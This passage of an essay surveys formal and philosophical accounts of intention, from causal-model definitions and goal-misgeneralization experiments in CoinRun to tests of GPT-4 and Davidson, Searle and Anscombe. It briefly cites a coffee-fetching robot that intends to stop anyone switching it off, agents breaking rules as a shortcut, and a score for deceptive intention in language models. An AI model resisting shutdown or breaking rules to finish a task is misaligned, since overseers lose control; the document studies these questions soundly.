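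The last refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lead a submarine into a minefield, which is equally likely to lie to the east or the west. The signal gets through 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise the submarine picks one of the two directions at random. It therefore reaches the minefield 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the spy always signalled the wrong direction. To make the wrong signals just as good for the spy, we need to guarantee that the submarine reaches the minefield only in the cases where the signal gets through. If the signal is lost and the submarine enters the minefield by chance, it would have done so whatever the spy had sent, so the spy did not intentionally cause this. The spy therefore intends to cause the outcome only in settings where the signal gets through.

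### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues use a *structural causal influence model*, which is a structural causal model with a decision variable, one or more utility variables, and no equation for the decision. A policy supplies that equation by specifying what the agent does for each thing she may observe. The model represents the agent's beliefs. It is her only causal model, so a setting here is just a context.

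A *contextual intervention* guarantees an outcome only in specified settings. It gives a variable a chosen value in those settings and keeps the variable's usual equation in all the others.

Suppose the agent follows a policy π, and let REF(π) be the reference set of policies she could have followed instead. Take a set of variables Y, and let W specify a set of settings for each of them. Write EU(π′, Y as under π in W) for the expected utility of an alternative policy π′ when each variable in Y has, in its own settings, the value it would have had under π. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if O belongs to some Y, and e is among the settings that W specifies for O, such that:

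- **(a)** EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, Y as under π in W) for some π′ in REF(π).
- **(b)** Y and W are minimal: no smaller set of variables or settings satisfies (a).

This handles the lottery better than the 2018 definition, which counted only the jackpot as intended. Suppose a ticket costs $2, the chance of winning the jackpot is worth $1.50 to the buyer, and the chance of winning a smaller prize is worth $1. Buying the ticket is then worth a net 50 cents. If she were guaranteed either prize without a ticket, in the draws where her ticket would have won it, not buying would be the better option. She therefore intends to win the jackpot in some settings and the smaller prize in others.

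However, requiring the settings to be minimal can exclude too much. Suppose a doctor treats an infection that has a common form, which has a probability of 90 per cent, and a rare form. The treatment cures both, and neither clears up without it. If a cure is worth 100 and the treatment's unpleasantness subtracts 20, treating is worth 80. Guaranteeing recovery from the common form alone makes not treating worth 90, which is more than 80. Guaranteeing recovery from the rare form alone makes it worth only 10. If the patient turns out to have the rare form and the treatment cures him, the definition implies that the doctor did not intentionally cause his recovery. If the treatment subtracted only 5, treating would be worth 95, and the definition would imply that she intended his recovery from either form.

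Louis's intention to kill Sibella depended on the risk of jail for the same reason. One remedy would be to count every setting in which the agent gets a better outcome from the chosen policy than from the alternative, even if a smaller set is enough to remove the agent's reason to act.

### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues argue that the 2018 definition has two faults. Their example is an algorithm that recommends programmes, and its goal is to keep a user watching. She watches a programme if it is addictive or matches her mood, which may be for comedy or drama. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it cannot influence.

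Suppose that the viewer wants comedy 40 per cent of the time, wants drama 40 per cent and falls asleep 20 per cent. The algorithm gets 0 if she stops watching, 1 if she watches and 2 if she falls asleep. Always showing addictive programmes is worth 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 on average. Always showing comedy is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, because she stops watching when she wants drama.

By the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends to affect what she does, because always showing comedy would also be worth 1.2 if we fixed what she does. The best value of that variable is that she falls asleep. The definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends her to fall asleep and does not intend her to watch. But the algorithm cannot influence whether she falls asleep, and it shows her addictive programmes to get her to watch.

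Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both answers. Always showing comedy would be just as good as showing addictive programmes if she were guaranteed to watch when she wants drama. She falls asleep equally often under both policies, so no minimal set includes the settings in which she falls asleep. The same reasoning applies to when she wants comedy if we compare addictive programmes with always showing drama.

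A modeller could also avoid the two faults by using separate variables for whether she falls asleep and whether the app keeps playing. The 2018 definition would then imply that the algorithm intends the app to keep playing but does not intend her to fall asleep. The newer definition is less sensitive to the choice of variables, but it still depends on the reference set. Matching the user's mood is also worth 1.2, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer addictive programmes to helpful ones. If the helpful policy is the reference, the algorithm intends nothing by showing addictive programmes.

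### Causes in the agent's own model

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, her decision is an actual cause of it in her own causal model. Suppose Alice's plants would have grown in some setting without water. Guaranteeing their growth in that setting would change nothing, so a minimal set would not include that setting. In every setting where she intends the plants to grow, their growth therefore depends on her watering them.

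This argument shows that her decision is a but-for cause, which is more than the theorem requires. Ward and colleagues conclude that nobody intentionally causes an outcome that would have been the same under every policy. That is true if the agent has a single reason, but can be false if she has two.

Suppose Suzy wants the bottle to shatter, which is worth 10 to her. Billy will throw if she does not, but he has a sore shoulder, so his throwing is worth −1 to her. Throwing her own rock is worth −0.5, so her total value if she throws is 9.5. The table shows the value of not throwing when we hold outcomes fixed as they would have been if she had thrown.

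| What we fix | Value of not throwing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| The bottle shatters | 9 |
| Billy does not throw | 0 |
| Both | 10 |

Only fixing both removes her reason to throw. She therefore intentionally causes the bottle to shatter, although it would have shattered whatever she did. This answer is not absurd, since she might say she threw to break the bottle so that Billy wouldn't have to.

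The theorem still holds. If we hold fixed that Billy does not throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause. In general, we can show that the decision is an actual cause by holding fixed the other outcomes in the minimal set. But Ward and colleagues hold nothing fixed in their proof, so it does not cover cases like this one.

### Reading a diagram

A causal model can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from her decision to the outcome and on to her utility. She cannot influence the outcome unless a path leads to it from her decision, and guaranteeing the outcome cannot make another policy any better unless a path leads from it to her utility.

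Conversely, they prove that for any diagram with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent intends the outcome. A designer who knows only the diagram can therefore rule out an intention but cannot establish one. For example, suppose Ana likes her neighbour and would rather keep smoke out of the neighbour's washing. A path then leads from Ana's decision through the smoke to her utility, but she does not burn the garage in order to produce smoke.

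The same test applies to *instrumental control incentives*, defined in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021). Here we imagine that an agent could choose an extra action purely for its effect on one variable, while her real action determines everything else. She has an instrumental control incentive for that variable if the extra choice would change her expected utility whichever optimal policy she follows. Ana has one for the smoke, because she would prefer to burn the garage while keeping the air clear. Control over the smoke would be useful to her, but this doesn't show that the smoke is a reason for what she does.

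Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to a system that recommends content and earns utility from clicks. The posts it shows can change people's opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may gain by changing opinions. They suggest rewarding the system instead for clicks predicted without taking account of changes in opinion. Changing opinions then no longer affects the system's utility, although the system still has a reason to show people what they like.

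### From beliefs to behaviour

The utility-based definition requires us to know the agent's causal model and utilities. The behavioural definition depends only on whether she would change her policy. The two definitions agree if we assume that her policy is the best one under every intervention and that she departs from the alternative policy only when she gains by doing so.

To see why, suppose she changes from π to π′ when we fix some outcomes at the values they have under π. Fixing them does not affect how good π is, and she always follows the best policy, so π′ must now be at least as good as π, which is condition (a). Conversely, suppose that fixing the outcomes makes π′ at least as good as π. If π′ is now better, she must change. If the two are equally good, she changes only because of the second assumption. Without it, a person who enjoyed the walk to the garden just enough to make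 up for the effort might keep watering plants that would grow anyway.

The first assumption requires Ana's beliefs about what her actions do to be accurate. Suppose her insurer has cancelled her policy but she never received the letter. The behavioural test fixes outcomes at the values they really have when she burns the garage, so there is no payout to guarantee. The test therefore misses her intention to collect the money, while the utility-based definition includes it because she expects to be paid.

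The proof also needs the reference set to contain whatever policy the agent would switch to. If we guaranteed Daniel's five schools, he would switch from programme 1 to programme 2. The behavioural definition therefore implies that he intends to support schools but not clinics, the conclusion Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced reference sets to avoid.

Another problem is that the behavioural definition ascribes intentions to thermostats. One response is to measure how far a system behaves as though it had a goal. This is difficult because, for any behaviour, we can invent a utility function that the behaviour maximises. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that avoids this difficulty by allowing the utility function to depend only on variables other than the system's own actions, such as the states of its environment.

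### Ashton's requirements

Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* lists requirements that a definition of intent should meet for courts to use it. Ward and colleagues summarise these as seven requirements and compare their own definition with each.

| Requirement | Ward and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that her action can cause the result | Met: her decision is an actual cause in her own model |
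| The result need not be likely | Met in most cases |
| Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own beliefs | Met: the model represents her beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Met, with some interpretation |
| Necessary means to an intended end are intended | Met in the standard cases |
| Near-certain side effects can count as obliquely intended | Not met: the definition covers only direct intent |
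| Intending a future result requires commitment to act | Met if choosing a policy counts as commitment |

Under the definition, an assassin who takes a long shot intends to kill, because the small chance of hitting his target is his only reason to shoot. But the definition can exclude an unlikely outcome when a likelier one already justifies the action. For example, a doctor who cures the rare form of an infection may not count as intending to, if the likelier prospect of curing the common form was reason enough to give the treatment.

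Because the definition is about settings, it needs some interpretation when an attempt fails. If the assassin misses, he did not intentionally cause a death in the actual setting. He did so only in other settings he thought possible, and we have to interpret his intention to kill in that sense. The definition can then handle Ashton's example of a bomber who has unknowingly bought a dud from the police, because the bomber's own model includes settings in which the bomb explodes.

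Ward and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches coffee to show how an agent can intend the means to an end. The robot has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. If any of these results were guaranteed, the robot could skip the corresponding step, so it intends all of them.

Ashton's original list also requires that a court judge intent as it was when the agent acted. The definition meets this requirement as long as the modeller uses the beliefs the agent had then, not what the agent learned later.

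### Agents in a video game

The behavioural definition lets researchers look for intentions in systems whose beliefs they cannot inspect. Ward and colleagues apply it to earlier experiments with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they placed it at random after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of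 each level learned to collect them wherever they were.

Counting coins would not show whether an agent intends to get the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. This small gap may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

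Ward and colleagues infer that the first agent did not intend to get the coin, because it still ran to the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it. They infer that the agent with more varied training did intend to get the coin, because it went there instead.

This experiment differs slightly from the one the definition describes. The definition concerns whether the agent would still cross the level if it were guaranteed the coin whatever it did, but putting the coin in front of the agent only makes it easier to get. The second agent's policy also may not have changed, because "go to the coin" is a single rule that produces different movements when the coin is in different places. Still, the experiment shows that one agent was following the coin and the other was not, which is good evidence about their goals.

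The CoinRun example also casts doubt on a simpler way to identify an agent's desires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* suggests that an agent could be said to desire a result if it is directly rewarded for it. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded only for the coin but still ran past it.

Langosco and colleagues found a related problem with means and ends. They trained an agent in a game that rewards it for opening chests, each of which needs a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have stopped when it had enough.

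### GPT-4 and the translation

In the same 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to the language model GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, added words that fixed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its response changed.

In one example, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin if he was not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make him seek medical help.

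They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but not if he had suggested an apple. It therefore intended him to say "banana" but not "apple". In another version, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at monkeys until he said the word, and then moved on to bananas, as expected if "monkey" was a means to "banana".

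The test gave a doubtful result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the definition it had translated the instructions in order to teach him.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs and it had not intended to teach him. Or it may have recognised them from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once he mentioned C-4. In that case the added sentence changed its goals, and teaching him may have been intentional.

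Under either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A better comparison would name C-4 in both prompts and vary only whether the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused both times, the user's knowledge would have made no difference. The ambulance example has a similar weakness, because aspirin may also be safer to take when an ambulance is on its way.

This problem is hard to avoid with language models, since the usual way to tell a model that an outcome is guaranteed is to add words to its prompt, which may affect it in other ways. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose beliefs we can work out from their behaviour because we can usually guess whether they want to eat, flee, fight or mate. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of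 the two fit the same behaviour.

### Measuring evidence of intention

A different method compares what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done to bring an event about. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, apply it to *Markov decision processes*. In these models the world moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agent's action. For a given state, let P be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under consideration would give. They then define two quantities:

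scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much influence the agent has over the event. The quotient is 1 if she makes the event as likely as she can, and 0 if she makes it as unlikely as she can. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent has more influence. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the average scope of agency is at least 0.5.

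They test the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so the collision alone gave little evidence of intent. They then generated similar collisions with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope was 0.50, which they count as evidence that the car meant to hit the pedestrian. When they compared three driving policies, the final quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. The result for the policy with a quotient of 0.53 was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

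The measure cannot separate intended outcomes from side effects. By burning her garage, Ana makes both the payout and the smoke as likely as she can, so her quotient is 1 for each. Generating more scenarios in the same way would not help, because every one must end in the event under investigation. A high quotient shows that the agent acted as someone with that aim would have, but she may have had another. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they can claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their model does not represent the agent's beliefs.

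### Later tests of language models

The utility-based definition requires an agent's utilities, which researchers can estimate for a language model by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences give models a reason to act. They first ranked outcomes for each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94.4 per cent of further choices on average.

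They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

Zhou and Ackerman reversed Ward and colleagues' test, which guarantees an outcome whatever the agent does, by making the outcome depend on how well the model wrote. If the models wrote to bring about the outcomes they preferred, they should have written better for outcomes they preferred more. Across 8,400 pairs of entries, the judges preferred the entry with the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (excluding ties), no better than chance.

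The models could have written better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. They may not have believed that a sponsor would pay. But they did take some account of consequences, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no stated consequence. A model's choices between outcomes are therefore a poor guide to the utilities in the definition, at least for tasks like these.

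*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to testing for means and ends. It gives language-model agents realistic tasks in which a rule-breaking shortcut would help them succeed. The agents rarely broke the rules, and making the shortcut more useful or indispensable had more effect on how often they did than raising the stakes or telling them that their existence was at risk. We would expect this if the agents broke rules as a means to finishing the task. The results gave no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

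Other proposals use "intention" for something less closely tied to the reasons for a particular action. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives models pairs of equally difficult tasks with different correct answers. A model that aims only to be correct should do equally well on both, so the paper uses any difference as a score for "deceptive intention". A habit of answering yes could also produce a difference, and the paper acknowledges that the score alone does not establish deception. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose averaging five scores, for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They have not yet tested the proposal, and we could not tell from a general score which outcomes a system intended by a given action.

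A test of what a model is trying to do may also not show where its goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that if training, a prompt or surrounding software already supplies a goal that explains the behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has a further goal of its own. GPT-4 tried to make the user say "banana" because Ward and colleagues had told it to. Their definition still counts this as an intention, just as an employee can intend to sell a car because her manager told her to.

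## Intention as a cause of action, and the view that it is not a cause

The formal definitions identify the outcome an agent is aiming at, but leave largely open how her aim has to be connected to her movements. Suppose Ana strikes the match to get the insurance money. Philosophers disagree about whether wanting the money makes her hand move, though it is natural to think so. Their disagreement affects what a model of intention should contain. If intentions are causes, a modeller can represent them with variables, like any other cause, but such a model misrepresents them if they are not.

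### Davidson's "because"

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons for action could not be causes, and Donald Davidson was mainly responsible for ending that consensus. He did so with a 1963 paper, now the first chapter of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do them or thinking them a duty, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together her *primary reason*. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it does not give him a reason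 for alerting the prowler.

Davidson argues that reasons cause actions. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, thinks exercise would help, and exercises. He may still not be exercising for that reason, since he might be doing it only to please a friend. We therefore need to explain the difference between "he exercised *and* he had this reason" and "he exercised *because* he had this reason". Davidson says that in the second case the reason caused the exercise. He thinks we should accept this answer unless somebody offers another account of the "because".

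Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. In an example from A. I. Melden, a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and that this is how to do it. The context lets us see the movement as a signal. Davidson replies that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but nothing in the context shows it was *the* reason he raised it. He might have been waving to someone.

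Davidson also answers the objection that reasons cannot be causes because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light seems logically tied to turning it on. He points out that such ties depend on how we describe the events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause.

The other objection is that causes require laws, and no strict laws connect reasons with actions. Davidson answers with an example in which a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages, but a law may cover the two events under other descriptions. Likewise, the laws that cover reasons and actions may use the terms of neurology or physics.

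In 1963, Davidson thought that "the intention with which he did it" only redescribed an action in terms of its primary reason and did not refer to any state of mind. He later changed his mind because people can intend to do something without taking any steps towards it, such as a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone since has agreed with him that intention for the future cannot be reduced to action.

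### Causes that take the wrong route

Ten years after the first paper, Davidson described a case in which a reason causes exactly the behaviour it would justify, but the agent does not act for that reason. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. He never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally.

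Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. It would not help to require that the climber's desire and belief first make him want to loosen his hold, because that want could unnerve him too. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

The climber's causal chain goes wrong between his state of mind and the movement of his hand, but causal chains can also go wrong in the outside world. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that for the killing to be intentional, events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning, in which pulling the trigger fires a bullet that wounds and kills the victim.

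A causal model lets us state Armstrong's proposal exactly. The gunman's own model contains a path from the trigger to the death, and we can check whether the actual death came about along that path. It did not, because the pigs are not on it. The check depends on the choice of variables, though, since a model whose only variables are the shot and the death cannot represent whether the shot killed by bullet or by stampede.

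Roderick Chisholm's example combines an internal fault with a mistake about the world. A nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

A belief about dependence does not help with the internal fault. Two climbers might both want to be rid of the weight and both believe that this depends on their grip. One decides to let go and opens his hand, while the other trembles and loses his hold. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so a definition that mentions only these cannot distinguish between them. We can infer from it that either man would be aiming to be rid of the weight if he let go for that reason, but we cannot infer which man let go for that reason.

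### The climber and the nephew in the formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss both cases. They count an action as intended only if the agent had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. They argue that the climber had no alternative by the time he let go, so he did not intend to let go. They add that if he had not been upset, he would have had other options, so he might have let go intentionally at the same moment.

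This gives the right answer, but only because of how the modeller sets up the case. Letting go may well be the climber's best option, since it would free him from weight and danger. If the model includes holding on as an alternative, the definition implies that he intended to let go. To know that the model should leave out this alternative, the modeller must already know that nerves, not a decision, opened the climber's hand, which is what the definition was supposed to determine.

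A lack of alternatives does not seem to be the right explanation either. Suppose that another climber calmly decides to let go, and does so just when a cramp would have opened his hand anyway. He could not have kept his grip, but he still let go intentionally. Davidson considers cases of this kind and concludes that even if the agent would have done the thing in any case, whether he does it *intentionally* depends on him. A modeller could give this climber the options of deciding to let go and not deciding to, but the definition would then rely on a variable for his decision, which is very close to the intention it was supposed to define.

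Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's treatment of the nephew is better. They say that he would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, because the pedestrian was extremely unlikely to be his uncle. Suppose that the nephew assigns a utility of 100 to his uncle's death and −200 to a stranger's, and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the pedestrian is his uncle. Hitting the pedestrian then has an expected utility of 0.1 − 199.8 = −199.7, compared with 0 for missing him. The definition therefore implies that the nephew did not intend to hit the pedestrian. Because this follows from the nephew's beliefs and preferences, the modeller does not have to decide in advance that it was an accident.

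However, this explanation depends entirely on the mistaken identity. Suppose the nephew recognises his uncle crossing the road, and the sight agitates him so much that he loses control. The crash is as much an accident as before, but hitting the pedestrian now has a utility of 100, so the definition implies that he intended to hit him, unless the modeller again says that he had no alternative. With the same utilities, the nephew only needs to be two-thirds sure that the pedestrian is his uncle for the definition to imply this.

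Ward and colleagues' utility-based definition has the same difficulty, because the modeller must first decide whether to represent the climber's loosening hand as a decision. Their behavioural definition seems more promising, because it depends on what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. It correctly distinguished the petrified Beth, who was too frightened to move, from the hostile Beth, who kept still so that Dan would die.

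But the behavioural definition fails for the nervous climber. Suppose a rescuer is certain to take the other man's weight, whatever the climber does. The climber then has no reason to think of letting go, so he does not become nervous and his grip holds. Because guaranteeing the outcome changes his behaviour, the definition wrongly implies that he originally let go in order to be rid of the weight. The petrified Beth's fear had nothing to do with her wish for Dan's death, whereas the climber's nerves came from the same desire and belief that would have given him a reason to act.

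### Searle's self-referring intentions

In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle makes causation part of what an intention represents. On his view, if I intend to raise my arm, the content of my intention is that this very intention should cause my arm to go up. If someone else lifts my arm, it rises, but I do not carry out my intention. Searle thus places causation both in the content of the agent's attitudes and in the link between her mind and her body, while other theorists keep the two separate.

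The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that intentions always represent themselves as causes of action. If I intend to skip breakfast and then skip it because I forget about it, I seem to have done what I intended, though not intentionally. If my intention had represented itself as the cause, it would have gone unfulfilled, because I skipped breakfast through forgetting.

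Searle also distinguishes a *prior intention*, formed in advance, from an *intention in action*, which accompanies the movement. This distinction handles the standard cases well. The nephew had a prior intention to kill his uncle but no intention in action to hit the man in the road, and the climber had no intention in action to open his hand.

An intention to be doing something now can still cause the intended movement in the wrong way. In another example from the encyclopedia, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, but the intention makes him nervous, and his nerves make him shake. His intention has caused his body to shake, as its content requires, but he has not shaken intentionally. Searle has a further condition that might exclude this case. *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) quotes him as saying that in deviant cases either the content does not do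 the causing or the causal relations lack "plannable regularity". But a man's nerves might make him shake every time he intended to, without his ever shaking intentionally.

Some philosophers think no account of the right causal route from intention to action will succeed. Others appeal to *guidance*, in which the intention keeps directing the movement while it goes on. A climber who is deliberately letting go will free his glove if it catches on the rope, and will tighten his grip if he sees that his companion has found a foothold. These adjustments are absent when he loses his grip because his hand is trembling. This account need not be circular, because guidance also occurs outside intentional action.

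We could use the idea of guidance to improve the behavioural test. We would guarantee the outcome after the climber has thought of letting go but before his hand opens, rather than from the beginning. The deliberate climber would then keep hold, while the nervous one would probably lose his grip anyway. This only partly improves the test, because learning of the guarantee might also calm the nervous climber, and some acts, such as pulling a trigger, happen too fast to correct.

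### Intention as desire and belief

In his later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson took an intention to be an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues instead that in human beings an intention is nothing more than a desire in the right circumstances. A person intends that something be so if, for some behaviour and some situation:

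1. she desires that it be so;
2. she believes that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour would then make the desired result more likely;
3. if she believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would produce motivational force that caused her to begin the behaviour, without any more practical reasoning.

The second condition is that the agent believes the action makes the outcome more likely. This excludes the woman who eats breakfast before sunrise, because she does not think that eating makes the sunrise any more likely. It includes a basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out. He knows that such shots rarely go in, but he intends to score and believes that shooting makes it more likely that he will.

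In Sinhababu's account, motivational force is the strength of the desire multiplied by the increase in probability. If two desires jointly cause an action, the agent has two intentions, like someone who drinks whisky both for its taste and to get drunk. This gives a more stable answer about Louis, whose intention to kill Sibella depended on the risk of jail under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Under Sinhababu's, he intends to kill both her and Rufus as long as both desires help cause his action.

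The third condition is causal, and it excludes someone who has a desire and a relevant belief but has not yet combined them. Whether it also excludes the nervous climber depends on what "motivational force" means. His desire and belief do cause his hand to open, so to exclude him we would have to say that nerves are not motivational force. That may well be true, but it is another way of saying that his desire and belief caused the movement in the wrong way. Sinhababu explicitly declines to give an account of acting intentionally, so he does not need to settle this.

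### Anscombe's alternative

Elizabeth Anscombe denied that the relation between an intention and the act that carries it out is causal. In *Intention*, she treats "intentional" as referring to a form of description. We describe events in this form when we can attach "in order to" to them, and when it makes sense to ask "Why?" in a way that calls for the agent's reason. Compagno illustrates the point with a boulder that rolls down a slope past a tree. The boulder does not fail to hit the tree, because hitting it was never its aim.

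Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. This suggests a way to explain, without mentioning causal routes, why the climber did not let go intentionally. If someone asked him why he let go, he would reply that he hadn't meant to and that his hand had slipped. Unlike a man who lets go deliberately, he had to find out what his hand was doing.

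Critics doubt that such knowledge is always present. Davidson describes a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. The man may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the last one is legible. In Sinhababu's example, a wizard has convinced a girl called Bridget that if she ever intends to bounce in her chair, she will freeze and it will only seem to her that she is bouncing. A demon then appears who eats anyone who is not bouncing. Bridget bounces intentionally to save her life, but she is 99 per cent sure that she is sitting still.

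Anscombe's followers must answer Davidson's question about what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. One answer is that acting for the sake of an end cannot be explained in terms of anything simpler. *Intentional Actions and Final Causes* argues that people can represent their ends and consciously begin their actions only because their actions already have this purposive structure. On Davidson's view, actions have that structure because people represent their ends.

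The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for treating purpose as basic. If Ana burns the garage in order to get the money, it follows that she wants the money and thinks the fire will help her get it. A causal theorist can explain this easily, since on the causal view that desire and belief caused her to act. Someone who treats purpose as basic has to explain why acting for a purpose always involves such a desire and belief.

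Both sides can accept that intention involves a belief that the result depends on the action. In 1957, decades before the formal definitions, Anscombe remarked in a passage that Compagno quotes that we in some way contradict a person's intention if we tell them that the result won't happen even if they act, or that "it will happen whether you do P or not". She rejects the view that the intention is a further event or state that sets the body moving.

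### Marking what the agent wants

Compagno turns Anscombe's view into a formal method, which he first set out in *Final models* (2023). He argues that a cause brings about all its effects, while an intention selects some of them. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and a person cannot smoke and get only one of them, but people smoke for the pleasure and not for the damage. Compagno concludes that an intention is not a cause and that no variable in a causal model should represent it.

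He adds marks to the model instead. In his example, oxygen and wood cause a fire, and the fire causes heat and light. A *final model* is a causal model in which one variable carries the mark *do*, to show that an agent intervened on it, and at least one of its effects carries the mark *want*. To represent people who light fires for warmth, we put *do* on the fire and *want* on the heat. Compagno then contrasts two statements:

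- **Causal:** if not A, then not B. Without the fire, there would be no heat.
- **Intentional:** if not want(B), then not do(A). If the agent did not want heat, she would not light the fire.

We can test the second kind of statement by changing an effect and seeing whether people still perform the action. If people leave the fireplace unlit on hot days but otherwise light it whether the room is bright or dark, this is evidence that they want heat and not light. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) calls such changes *interference*. For example, we could forbid some athletes to enter competitions. If they train as much as before, they were probably not training for medals.

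Interference is harder when one effect leads to another. Suppose exercise makes people lose weight, and losing weight makes them fit. We cannot block the weight loss without also blocking the fitness. Compagno therefore suggests blocking only the fitness, with a protein-free diet. People who then stop exercising wanted to be fit, while those who carry on may only have wanted to lose weight.

The method has two limits that the definitions based on belief and utility largely avoid. First, testing one effect at a time misses both aims of an athlete who would train for either medals or fitness alone, just as it missed the aims of the bomber with two insurance policies. Second, the test can detect an intention only if the action really causes the intended effect. Compagno accepts that it cannot detect the intention of someone who performs magical rites to stay healthy. It also cannot detect Ana's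 wish for a payout after the insurer has cancelled her policy.

### The heater and the twin model

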